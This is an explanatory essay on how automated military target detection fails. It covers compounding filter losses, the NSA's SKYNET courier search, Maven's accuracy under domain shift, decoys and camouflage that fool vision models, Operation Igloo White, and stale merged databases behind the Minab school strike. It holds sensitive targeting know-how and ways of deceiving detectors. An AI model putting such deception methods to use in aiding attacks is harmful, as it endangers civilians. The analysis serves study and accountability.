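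To apply the rule, a unit first has to convert confidence scores into probabilities, which it can do by tallying how many past alerts at each score were launchers. If 12 of the last 400 alerts with scores near 0.7 turned out to be launchers, then a score of 0.7 means about a 3 percent chance of a launcher in that area. The conversion fails when the base rate changes. If a score means a 50 percent chance in a sector where one tile in 100 shows a launcher, the same score means about a 2 percent chance in a sector where one tile in 5,000 does, even if launchers and tractors look exactly the same in both places.

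### Losses along a chain of filters

The detector is only one of several steps at which a launcher can drop out. Suppose that the detector, the tracking software and the ranking each keep 90 percent of the launchers that reach them. If their errors are independent, meaning that a loss at one step is no more likely for a launcher that was hard to spot at another, the chain keeps

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

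or 72.9 percent. Of 200 launchers, about 146 reach the analyst. A supplier who quotes 90 percent for each component is telling the truth, but the system loses more than a quarter of the launchers.

If all three steps would miss the same launchers, the chain keeps 90 percent, because every launcher that passes the detector also passes the other two steps. Real chains probably fall between this case and one where each step's errors are independent. Netting that lowers a launcher's confidence score also makes its track patchy and its rank low, so the errors overlap, but a tracker can also lose a launcher for other reasons, such as a barn blocking the sensor's view. Measuring the combined loss requires testing the whole chain.

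When every filtering step misses the same launchers, more launchers get through in total, but the losses are less random. The missed launchers are likely to be the well-hidden ones, which may belong to the enemy's most careful crews. An analyst who estimates the enemy's strength by adding 10 percent for misses would get the number roughly right but still have a false picture of where the launchers are.

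Engineers accept these losses because a second filter can remove many false alarms. Suppose that, in the million-tile example, a slower, more thorough model rechecks the 10,178 alerts, keeps 90 percent of the launchers and rejects 90 percent of the false alarms. The analysts then get 162 launchers and about 1,000 false alarms, which is fewer alerts and more launchers than they got with the high threshold. But if the two models learned from the same images, both may mistake the same tractors for launchers, and the recheck would then remove far fewer false alarms.

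### Why a second sensor may add little

When sensors cover the same area, one can detect targets that another misses. Suppose a camera and a radar each have a recall of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, and both cover the million tiles. The unit can ask for an alert when either sensor detects something, or only when both do.

| Rule | Errors of the two sensors | Launchers found | False alarms |
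|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor | Independent | 198 | about 19,900 |
| Both sensors | Independent | 162 | about 100 |
| Either or both | Identical | 180 | 9,998 |

If the two sensors' errors are independent, the unit can raise recall by accepting a detection from either sensor, or raise precision from 1.8 percent to 62 percent by requiring both to agree. If their errors are identical, the second sensor improves neither recall nor precision, but the analyst sees two sensors agreeing and may feel more confident.

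For cases in between, let *m* be the share that each sensor misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this comes to 5.5 percent, or 11 missed launchers. Two independent sensors would have missed 2 and a single sensor 20, so a correlation of 0.5 removes half the benefit of adding a second sensor.

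Sensors miss the same targets when they share a weakness. A colour camera and an infrared camera on the same drone look from the same angle, so the same barn blocks both. Two satellites that pass at the same hour will both miss a crew that has learned to stay indoors then. A radar and a set of microphones share fewer weaknesses. Fog stops neither, and a wall that hides a launcher from the radar may not muffle its engine. An army buying one more sensor may therefore gain more from a mediocre one of a different type than from another copy of its best.

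### SKYNET, a historical case

Intelligence agencies seldom publish error rates for their filters. Some became public when The Intercept (2015) published slides that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The slides describe SKYNET, a programme that searched Pakistani phone records for couriers serving al-Qaeda's leaders. It used metadata, which shows when and where people used their phones and whom they contacted, but not what they said.

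According to the courier presentation, dated June 2012 and available in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), NSA analysts had the phone identifiers of seven known couriers and wanted to find strangers who behaved similarly among about 55 million others. The software described each phone by 80 features of its owner's travel, contacts and daily routine, rather than tracing calls outward from the couriers. A companion presentation in The Intercept's release lists behaviour that interested the agency, including trips between Peshawar and Lahore, overnight trips, frequent changes of SIM card and the use of phones only to receive calls.

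The analysts left out each courier in turn, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could find the one left out. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phones and assumed that none belonged to couriers. A simple detector, which measured how close each phone was to the couriers' average, wrongly flagged at least 20 percent of the random phones when it missed half the couriers. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, cut that to 0.18 percent. The analysts then searched old intelligence reports for the word "courier" and added phones from those reports with "interesting" travel patterns to the training data, which lowered the rate to 0.008 percent.

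Both of the lower false alarm rates in the slides applied only "if we're allowed to miss half" of the couriers. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out that 0.18 percent of 55 million people is about 99,000. At 0.008 percent, it is still 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers, which seems generous, the software would have found 500 of them. Precision would have been about 0.5 percent at the higher false alarm rate and 10 percent at the lower one.

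One slide names Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his work took him to the places and people that a courier would visit. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. The label probably did not come from SKYNET, because the slide also gives him a number from a US terrorism watch list, so the government seems to have had a file on him already. SKYNET added a high score that appeared to confirm the label.

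Zaidan's case differs from a random error. If he was the journalist he said he was, the software measured his movements correctly, and they did resemble a courier's. More data of the same kind would not have helped, since it would only have shown more such trips. Distinguishing him from a courier required knowing his occupation, which the slide shows somebody knew.

#### The statistical criticism

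Patrick Ball, a data scientist who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the NSA's assessment was worthless if the agency had tested the software on the same records it used for training, Nextgov reported. The slides show that the analysts avoided this with the couriers by holding each one out of the training data. The slides are less clear about the 100,000 random phones. If the analysts used the same phones for training and testing, the software had already been trained to treat them as harmless, and the true false alarm rate was higher than the measured one.

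The small sample sizes are a more serious weakness. Missing three or four couriers out of seven is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from below 20 percent to above 80 percent. A false alarm rate of 0.008 percent among 100,000 phones means eight phones. Chance could easily have made that number four or fifteen, which would change the estimate of 4,400 people to about 2,200 or 8,300. The seven couriers also worked for the same leadership, so finding one with the help of the other six does not show that the software could find couriers from a different network.

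The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) blames the base-rate fallacy, treating a low false alarm rate as proof that most alerts are right. The arithmetic supports the warning, but the slides do not show the NSA making that mistake. Its analysts also examined the top of the ranking, which is a rough check on precision. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, while a random selection would have included 0.64 on average. The software was about 33 times better than chance at finding phones that interested the agency. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track" but that much remained to do.

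That check is limited because the 21 were people the NSA had chosen to watch, not necessarily couriers. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 phones might have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to lorry drivers, and the slides give no way to tell. Still, the figure of 99,000 people wrongly flagged applies only if the NSA treated every phone above the threshold as suspect, rather than reading only the top 500. The Reasoner itself says the slides may show only a fragment of the whole.

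#### How the NSA used the list

The published documents do not establish what happened to people with high scores. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and critics linked this to SKYNET. But the travel presentation describes "analytic triage", with a "human in the loop" to evaluate the software's reports and set priorities. That would make SKYNET a way of choosing whose records an analyst read next. The NSA declined to explain how it used the results.

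The right threshold depends on what a high score leads to. If it led only to a closer look, the agency might reasonably have accepted 479 wrong names in 500 to find 21 right ones, though the people whose records it read might have disagreed. The Intercept notes that the CIA used phone patterns to follow one of al-Qaeda's couriers to bin Laden's hiding place, so finding a real courier could justify reading many irrelevant records. The same precision would be indefensible if a high score could lead to a missile strike.

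Zaidan sued, arguing that SKYNET had led the US government to put him on a list of people it might kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim because he had not alleged that the United States had targeted even one person from the SKYNET list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), the court was not persuaded that everyone in an intelligence database is also on the kill list. The judge ruled on Zaidan's allegations without hearing evidence on how the government chose its targets. The judge let Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five air attacks in Syria, continue with the same lawsuit, but an appeals court dismissed his case for lack of standing in January 2021, according to Klehm's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case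 for Lack of Standing* (2021).

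## Unfamiliar scenes, missing categories and deception

A detector's recall is measured on a particular set of images, and it can fall sharply when the terrain, weather, camera or equipment differs from what those images show. The unit using the detector may not notice, because the number of alerts can stay almost the same. Suppose the filter from the million-tile example moves to a snowy region, where its recall drops from 90 percent to 30 percent while its false alarm rate stays at 1 percent. It now finds 60 of the 200 launchers instead of 180, but the number of alerts falls by only about 1 percent, from 10,178 to 10,058.

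### Why new surroundings lower recall

In training, a detector can learn any regular difference between the objects people marked and the rest of the image. If most launchers in the training images stood on pale sand and cast a hard shadow, the shadow may add as much to the raw score as the launch tubes do. A launcher on a snowfield under cloud casts no hard shadow, so its score drops even though it is in plain view. Engineers call a feature like the shadow a "shortcut", and the difference between the training images and those the detector processes in use "domain shift".

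Sensor data can differ from a model's training data for many reasons. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines with cameras on drones and ground robots, lists soil, vegetation, shadows, slope, season and viewpoint among the causes. New equipment can also change the data. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (2026), recordings of small drones from a second microphone formed a separate cluster in the model's internal measurements, although the researchers expected little effect on its performance in that case.

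The best recent test on military footage comes from eight European institutes and companies. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from military sites in France and Norway. The footage was new and private, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. It showed tanks, howitzers and civilian cars, some of them partly hidden by trees, in snow or in rain. The detectors only had to mark each object as a person or a vehicle.

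The researchers scored the detectors by average precision, which they calculated by lowering the threshold step by step and averaging the precision at each level of recall. A perfect detector scores 100. The best detector scored 29.3 on the more lenient version, which counts a box as correct if its overlap with the hand-drawn box is at least 0.5. On a stricter version, which averages over ten overlap limits from 0.5 to 0.95, no detector reached 10 for small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) filmed from the air.

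The stricter score somewhat exaggerates the problem. Some detectors drew a box around a tank's hull but left out the barrel. If the hull is 70 pixels long and the barrel adds 25, the overlap is 70 ÷ 95, or 0.74. The box then fails five of the ten limits, although it would satisfy an analyst.

The researchers then trained the detectors further on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs. One mid-sized model's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on the aerial test footage but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on the ground test footage. All the aerial test footage came from France and all the ground test footage from Norway, so the test cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place.

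These were general-purpose detectors, so their scores do not indicate how well Maven's or Ukraine's detectors would do. The scores do suggest that an army would need to train even a good civilian model on military images, which is roughly what Liezenga and colleagues concluded.

### Maven's published accuracy

The public figures for Maven are older and come mostly from journalists. The early 80 percent figure comes from a 2017 trial in the Middle East. It had been about 60 percent a few days into the trial, before several software updates, according to UAS Vision. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, describes special operations troops in Somalia who disconnected the software because they found it useless. Even after they began to get some use from it, more than half of its detections were wrong.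 The early figures may therefore conflict because they describe different places and weeks.

In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report. Most of the training images showed deserts, and Maven's success rate dropped in other settings.

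Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

None of these percentages comes with a false alarm rate, and "correctly identified" could mean recall, precision or the share of objects given the right name. The Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms because it had no baseline for human performance, Manson said. Its members also argued that comparing algorithms directly with analysts was unfair, since software could search far more territory than any analyst and leave people to check what it found. The strength of that argument depends on whether anyone would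 otherwise have examined the area.

The figures are also dated. CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises of 2023 and 2024, but it gives no newer detection rate, and its evidence concerns speed and staffing. In those exercises, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

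### High scores for wrong answers

Confidence scores often stay high when a detector encounters something unfamiliar, so they don't warn analysts of the problem. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) highlighted an example from Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that performed well in ideal conditions. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

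The program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but its confidence was 90 percent. An analyst who took such scores at face value would expect 10 errors in 100 detections and get about 75. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and he did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology. His brief account doesn't give the number of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so readers can't tell which change reduced accuracy the most.

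A simplified example shows how a wrong answer can get a high score. The raw score *z* is a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers of the network have picked out. Suppose the launcher category uses only two:

*z* = 3*a* + 2*b* − 3

Here *a* measures long parallel edges and *b* measures a long wheeled chassis, and in the training images both stay between 0 and 1. A real launcher with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.85 has a raw score of 1.4, which the usual formula converts to a confidence score of 0.80. A new, sharper camera then films a trailer stacked with irrigation pipes. The many crisp edges raise *a* to 1.8, outside the training range, while *b* is 0.8. The raw score is 4.0 and the confidence score is 0.98.

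The trailer outscores the launcher because *a* is beyond the range in the detector's training data, and no term in the sum lowers the score when that happens. Raising the threshold makes the problem worse, since at 0.9 the unit would lose the launcher and keep the trailer.

Engineers can add a separate check that compares each picture's features with those of the training images and warns when they differ too much. This check also has misses and false alarms. The unit can also convert scores into probabilities by tallying past alerts, as described earlier, but a tally from the desert doesn't apply in the snowfield. The unit needs a new tally based on detections that someone has verified in the new place, and there are hardly any of those in the first days.

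### Missing categories and inherited labels

Detectors also fail in familiar terrain when it contains something nobody labelled. The software then either leaves the object out or assigns it the nearest category on the list, as with the tanks without turrets in Ukraine. A single "tank" category is enough for counting vehicles, but an analyst assessing whether an attack worked needs wrecks to be labelled separately. Annotators had little reason to do that with footage from the Middle East.

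A detector's categories and training images depend on what its makers could obtain. Manson said that the Maven team was offered several years of old drone video stored in cupboards but could not integrate it with its systems. Volunteers from the armed services did the first labelling inconsistently, and some became so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the images. A series of companies then took over, with mixed results. Labelling is now a large business, and the NGA has a $700 million contract for it.

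Inconsistent labels have a predictable effect on scores. A common training method penalises a score *s* by −ln *s* if the annotator marked the object and by −ln(1 − *s*) if the annotator did not. If a share *q* of annotators mark launchers under netting, the average penalty is

−*q* ln *s* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *s*)

which is smallest when *s* = *q*. So if four annotators in ten mark a netted launcher and six overlook it, training pulls the score for such launchers towards 0.4. A unit with a threshold of 0.6 will then miss nearly all of them, although four people in ten could recognise one.

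Even consistent labels can carry assumptions from an earlier war. Suppose that annotators working on footage of an insurgency have instructions to mark covered pickup trucks as suspected weapons carriers, because many of those in that valley were. The detector then flags covered pickups wherever it goes, including a farming district where they carry vegetables. Every annotator followed the instructions correctly, but the instructions contained a local fact that does not hold in the new district. (A label can also be right when someone makes it and wrong years later, which matters more once databases merge.)

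Civilian objects that resemble weapons are a particular danger. A detector needs many pictures of tractors with folded sprayers, not labelled as launchers, to learn the difference, and desert footage contains few. If a district has 400 sprayers and the detector flags a tenth of them, analysts get 40 false alarms, which may well outnumber the real launchers. The errors fall on the same farmers each time because their sprayers still look like launchers. As with the journalist whose travels resembled a courier's, analysts may need information about the owner rather than another picture to recognize the mistake.

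Some newer detectors let an analyst search for a category that was not on the original list by typing it in. This reduces the need for labelling, but the detector still depends on the pictures it was trained on. YOLO-World, a detector of this kind, scored 27.1 in the European test, slightly below the best score.

Another approach is to flag anything unusual without naming it. *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems* (Hart, 2020) describes how spectral sensors, which measure many wavelengths of light, can do this. This approach can also flag harmless events, such as weddings. Hart, an Air Force major, warns that if commanders habitually order strikes on the anomalies, analysts may come to treat the anomaly detector as a threat detector, even though the sensor has not changed.

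### Operation Igloo White

The US Air Force encountered several of these problems long before neural networks could recognise vehicles. From 1968 to early 1973, its Operation Igloo White used automated sensors to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths in Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. A group of academic scientists had proposed the sensor barrier to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in 1966, after bombing failed to stop the traffic.

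Aircraft dropped thousands of sensors along the roads. Some carried microphones and hung in the trees by their parachutes. Others buried themselves in the ground like darts to measure vibration, leaving only a plant-like antenna above ground. Their radios were weak, so aircraft circling overhead relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where IBM computers processed them and analysts studied the results.

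A single signal meant little, since thunder, bombs or an animal could set off a sensor. The Air Force therefore laid the sensors in strings along a road. A truck set them off one after another, while thunder tended to set them all off at once. The timing also showed speed and direction. If a convoy set off sensors 500 metres apart at one-minute intervals, it was moving at 30 kilometres an hour and would reach a point 5 kilometres further on in 10 minutes. The centre could pass that prediction to aircraft, whose crews sometimes bombed the point without seeing a truck.

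This was a sensible use of filtering. The trucks drove mostly at night, often under tree cover, and no number of observers could have watched all the roads. The sensors worked in darkness and bad weather, and much of the traffic they registered was almost certainly real.

North Vietnamese troops adapted by removing sensors they found, building bypasses, and moving supplies along routes without sensors. Accounts of the war also describe them playing recordings of truck engines, driving animals past the vibration sensors, and hanging up containers of urine to trigger devices that detected people by smell. The troops could do this without knowing anything about the computers, as long as they knew what the sensors measured. It is unclear how often these tricks worked, because a successful one would have looked like an ordinary convoy to staff at the centre.

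The Air Force's claim to have destroyed or damaged some 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71 was disputed. A 1971 US Senate staff report noted that the claimed kills exceeded the number of trucks that the American embassy in Laos believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. Reconnaissance aircraft found few wrecks, and airmen joked that a "great Laotian truck eater" consumed the missing ones by dawn.

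The Air Force had a partial answer, since the North Vietnamese towed damaged trucks away for repair or parts, and the jungle hid many of the rest. But its rules for counting kills were generous. A 1971 trial, in which a gunship fired at parked trucks, indicated that a truck could still be repairable after hits that counted as a kill. Crews also reported explosions and fires they had seen at night from thousands of metres up. North Vietnamese accounts published after the war put the losses in the thousands, substantial but far below the American total.

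Most of the kills in the inflated count came from aircrews' reports rather than from the computers, so the count does not prove that the sensors failed. But the sensors could not correct those reports. When a string of sensors went quiet after an attack, analysts in Thailand could not tell from the silence whether the trucks had burned, taken a bypass or stopped to wait, or whether the bombs had destroyed the sensors.

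### Decoys and disguise

A disguise can make a filter miss a real target, while a decoy can cause a false alarm and use up time or ammunition that could have gone to a real target. Suppose an army has 10 launchers and 30 convincing decoys, and the enemy's detector flags 90 percent of both. It raises alerts for 9 launchers and 27 decoys, so its precision is 25 percent even if it raises no other false alarms.

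Both sides in Ukraine have used decoys extensively. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Drones had filmed the copies and people then chose to fire, so decoys can work without automation. A filter can make the problem worse if it ranks an apparently valuable target first and leaves analysts less time to examine it.

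Russia covered the wings of some parked bombers with tyres. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres made it difficult for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. A human analyst looking at the same picture would still recognise the plane.

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) cites reports of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real weapons. The side that attacked the decoys reportedly lost about half its forces. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, takes this as a sign that capable opponents learn how automated ranking works. He may be right, but he does not identify the reports or show that software rather than officers picked the targets.

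He saw his other example himself, in a training exercise where he played on the enemy side, which used software to follow people through a hotel's surveillance cameras. A role-player from the opposing team slipped out by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. The software did not match him to the person it was tracking, so it moved that camera's feed down the list, below feeds with higher-scoring matches.

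Another sensor later suggested that the man had left the building. An analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised him by a slightly uneven walk. Talbert stresses that nothing had malfunctioned and that a single case proves little. Finding him required a second sensor, a surviving recording, and an analyst with time to review it.

### What retraining, other sensors and analysts recover

The usual response to these failures is to retrain the detector with pictures of whatever it got wrong. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how much of the lost accuracy this recovers for camouflaged vehicles when real pictures of them are scarce. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged, and tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types in camouflage. They then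 used an image generator to add camouflage to the training photographs. As a simpler alternative, they covered parts of the photographs with black bars. The table gives the detector's scores on the strict version of average precision.

| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
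| With black bars added | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With generated camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With a generator adapted to real camouflage | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Camouflage lowered the detector's score by 29.8 points, and training on generated camouflage recovered 13.1 of them, or 44 percent. Even training with black bars recovered 19 percent, probably because the detector learned to recognise vehicles that were only partly visible. The generator was poor at depicting multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against more than one kind of sensor, and the detector's score on it fell. Adapting the generator with 14 pairs of pictures fixed this but lost some of the gains on foliage and netting.

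The photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were mostly easy to see. The detector mainly struggled to tell similar types apart, so the experiment is weaker evidence about finding a hidden vehicle from the air. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) worked with aerial images. They generated artificial pictures of new areas and improved average precision there by 4 to 23 percent compared with training on the old area alone. Some of the team worked at the US Army's research laboratory.

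Maven is the main wartime example. Bateman and Manson (2026) recount in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* that in early 2022 the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian armoured column on the road to Kyiv and had the algorithm suppliers retrain their models, sometimes overnight. Manson says that detection scores, which had been 10 to 30 percent, began to recover, but she gives no final figure. By May, according to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets, with 267 sent on its busiest day. That figure measures output rather than accuracy, though Ukraine is unlikely to have kept using the locations if most had been wrong.

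Retraining happens after the detector has encountered new conditions, so it helps least in the opening days of a war. A military can collect images in advance. In 2023 the Pentagon began a large effort to gather pictures of Chinese ships, and it later showed the top US general an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy at sea still disappoints, Manson told The Wire China, and a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera. If the new training images come from the filter's own alerts, they will not include the objects it misses.

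Adding a different type of sensor can help where retraining can't. An infrared camera works at night and can help expose a wooden decoy launcher, which has no warm engine unless someone adds a heater. But every sensor has its own unfamiliar scenes. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) notes that infrared drone footage also varies with altitude, weather and the camera used, so a detector trained on one set may do badly on another. There is no good public figure for how much recall on military targets a second sensor restores when conditions change.

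*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found that understanding the limits of a detector's training data helps analysts anticipate its errors. An analyst who knows that a detector was trained only on desert images can distrust it when it finds nothing in a snowy forest, whatever scores the software displays.

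How much people recover also depends on what they are allowed to look at. Suppose Bloomberg's figures, 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for analysts, are recall on the same images. If analysts check only Maven's alerts and their errors are independent of Maven's, they find 0.6 × 0.84, or about 50 percent of the objects. If both examine everything and either can report an object, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.16, or about 94 percent. The more they miss the same objects, the closer the first figure gets to 60 percent and the second to 84 percent.

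Software can spot things that people miss even when they have watched the whole feed. During a live American raid, according to Kraus, an early Maven algorithm marked a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

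## Merged databases and machine-written summaries

Before anyone acts on a detection, software usually combines it with older records about the same place. This is data fusion, which merges reports from several sensors and databases into one record or map. It saves analysts from searching each system separately and can reveal contradictions, but it can also hide how old a report is, where it came from and how sure its author was. According to several news investigations, an outdated record led to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

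### How four records become one symbol

Suppose a military map has to show a warehouse at the edge of a town, and four systems hold a record of it.

| Record | Description | Last observation | Date of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, target database | Ammunition depot | 2014 | 2014 |
| B, regional headquarters' list, copied from A | Ammunition depot | 2014 | 2019 |
| C, planning file, copied from B | Ammunition depot | 2014 | 2026 |
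| D, imagery analyst's note | Probably a furniture shop | 2023 | 2023 |

The software first has to work out that the records describe the same building, even though their coordinates never agree exactly. If A's position is typically off by 30 metres in each direction and D's by 40, the two typically differ by √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres in each direction. To match 95 percent of true pairs, the software has to accept distances of up to 2.45 × 50, or about 122 metres. In a town, other buildings lie within that distance, so the software could attach a report about the clinic across the road to the depot. With a stricter limit, it would sometimes create two entries for one building, and anyone who opened the depot's entry would not see the analyst's note in the other.

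Next, the software has to choose between "depot" and "shop". If it takes a majority vote, it chooses "depot" by three to one. If it uses the most official source, it also chooses "depot". If it uses the newest record, the result depends on which date it checks. D has the latest date of observation, but C has the latest date of entry, because someone copied the old description into a new file this year. The date of entry is more likely to be available, because databases usually add it automatically, while a person has to type in the date of observation.

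The software then assigns a label from a fixed list. The database may have no field for the analyst's "probably", and if it allows only one label per site, a compound that is half barracks and half school has to be recorded as one or the other. Finally, the map shows the site as a single red symbol. The dates and the analyst's note may still be a few clicks away, but someone looking at 400 red symbols has no particular reason to click on this one.

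### Copies that look like confirmation

The three depot records also make the label look more certain than it is. Suppose planners start with even odds that the warehouse is military, and a source as good as A is four times as likely to report a depot when there is one as when there is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four for each independent report, so one report gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent, and three independent reports give 4³ = 64 to 1, or 98.5 percent.

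But B and C are copies, and they would repeat A's description whether it was right or wrong, so the chance that the description is right is still 80 percent. Software that counts them as separate reports lowers the apparent chance of error from 20 percent to 1.5 percent, even though no one has looked at the warehouse again.

Copies can be hard to recognise. People reword reports and omit their origin, and agencies disguise their sources to protect them, so two reports from one informant can seem to come from two different people. This happened without AI before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A presidential commission found in 2005 that virtually all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories had come from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had circulated almost 100 reports from him.

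A record that was correct when it was entered can also become wrong. If 1 percent of sites change their use each year, then 0.99⁷, or 93.2 percent, of seven-year-old labels are still right, and a list of 1,000 such labels contains about 68 wrong ones. The real rate is unknown and surely differs between a missile silo and an office building. A label from 2014 looks as certain as one from last week unless someone programs the software to lower the confidence of older labels.

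### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base in the same compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes commercial pictures from 2018 that show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The New York Times (2026) reported that the building had not always been a school and that it was unclear when the school opened.

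At least two missiles hit the Minab school on the first morning of the war, while teachers were trying to send the children home. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of an American Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Sources differ on how many people the school strike killed. In April the prosecutor of Minab County gave a final toll of 156, down from an earlier official figure of 168. His count included 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. By October, Airwars (2026), a non-profit that documents civilian deaths in air strikes, had identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports nearly 200 dead,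 including an estimated 120 children.

Some of the differences probably arose in copying. The New Arab cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, but Airwars found an earlier report that cited state media for 168 dead of all ages. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives Amnesty International's figures as 156 dead, including 120 children. These are the same as the prosecutor's figures, so they may not be a second count. Airwars still has an older total of 152 further down the same page.

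### How the old label survived

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed that the site had changed. The analyst left a note in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official database from which the US military develops its targets, people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg, whose story the Los Angeles Times carried. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but none of them updated the database. The New York Times had reported earlier that an analyst recognised the building as a likely school and told one other person.

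The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. It holds target lists and no-strike lists, which name places US forces must not attack. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB's deficiencies as long-standing. A more automated replacement, MARS, is in use alongside it but is years behind schedule. Analysts also record remarks on images in at least two other systems, which historically have not been connected to MIDB.

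The 2019 remark is therefore a case of too little data fusion. If the systems had shared their records, software could have shown "naval facility" and "school" together and flagged the conflict for someone to resolve. A bad rule for resolving conflicts might still have discarded the remark because it came from the less official source.

Records for places other than Minab have also been out of date. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some target data for Syria, where the United States had little experience of fighting, were 10 or 20 years old. Starting in 2017, intelligence staff updated several thousand outdated targets in North Korea and took more than a year to finish the critical ones. A military can therefore update such a database when it expects a war, but it needs time and new images.

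According to NDTV, The New York Times found that the picture planners used for Minab was seven years old and did not show the school. But a picture from 2019 should have shown the school's painted walls and football pitch, which were visible in commercial pictures a year earlier. Either the military's picture was older or less detailed than reported, or it did show the school and nobody recognised it. A newer picture would have solved the first problem but not necessarily the second.

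Three people told CNN that the targeting system had marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes on those targets anyway. The New Arab's summary of the report attributes the commanders' reason, "expediency", to all three sources, while Straight Arrow News attributes it to two. Neither summary gives the number of records that carried a warning. Ignoring the warnings would have been reckless if they appeared on 20 records in 1,000, but if they appeared on 700, they would have done little to distinguish the school from the other targets, though commanders would have known that most of their list was old.

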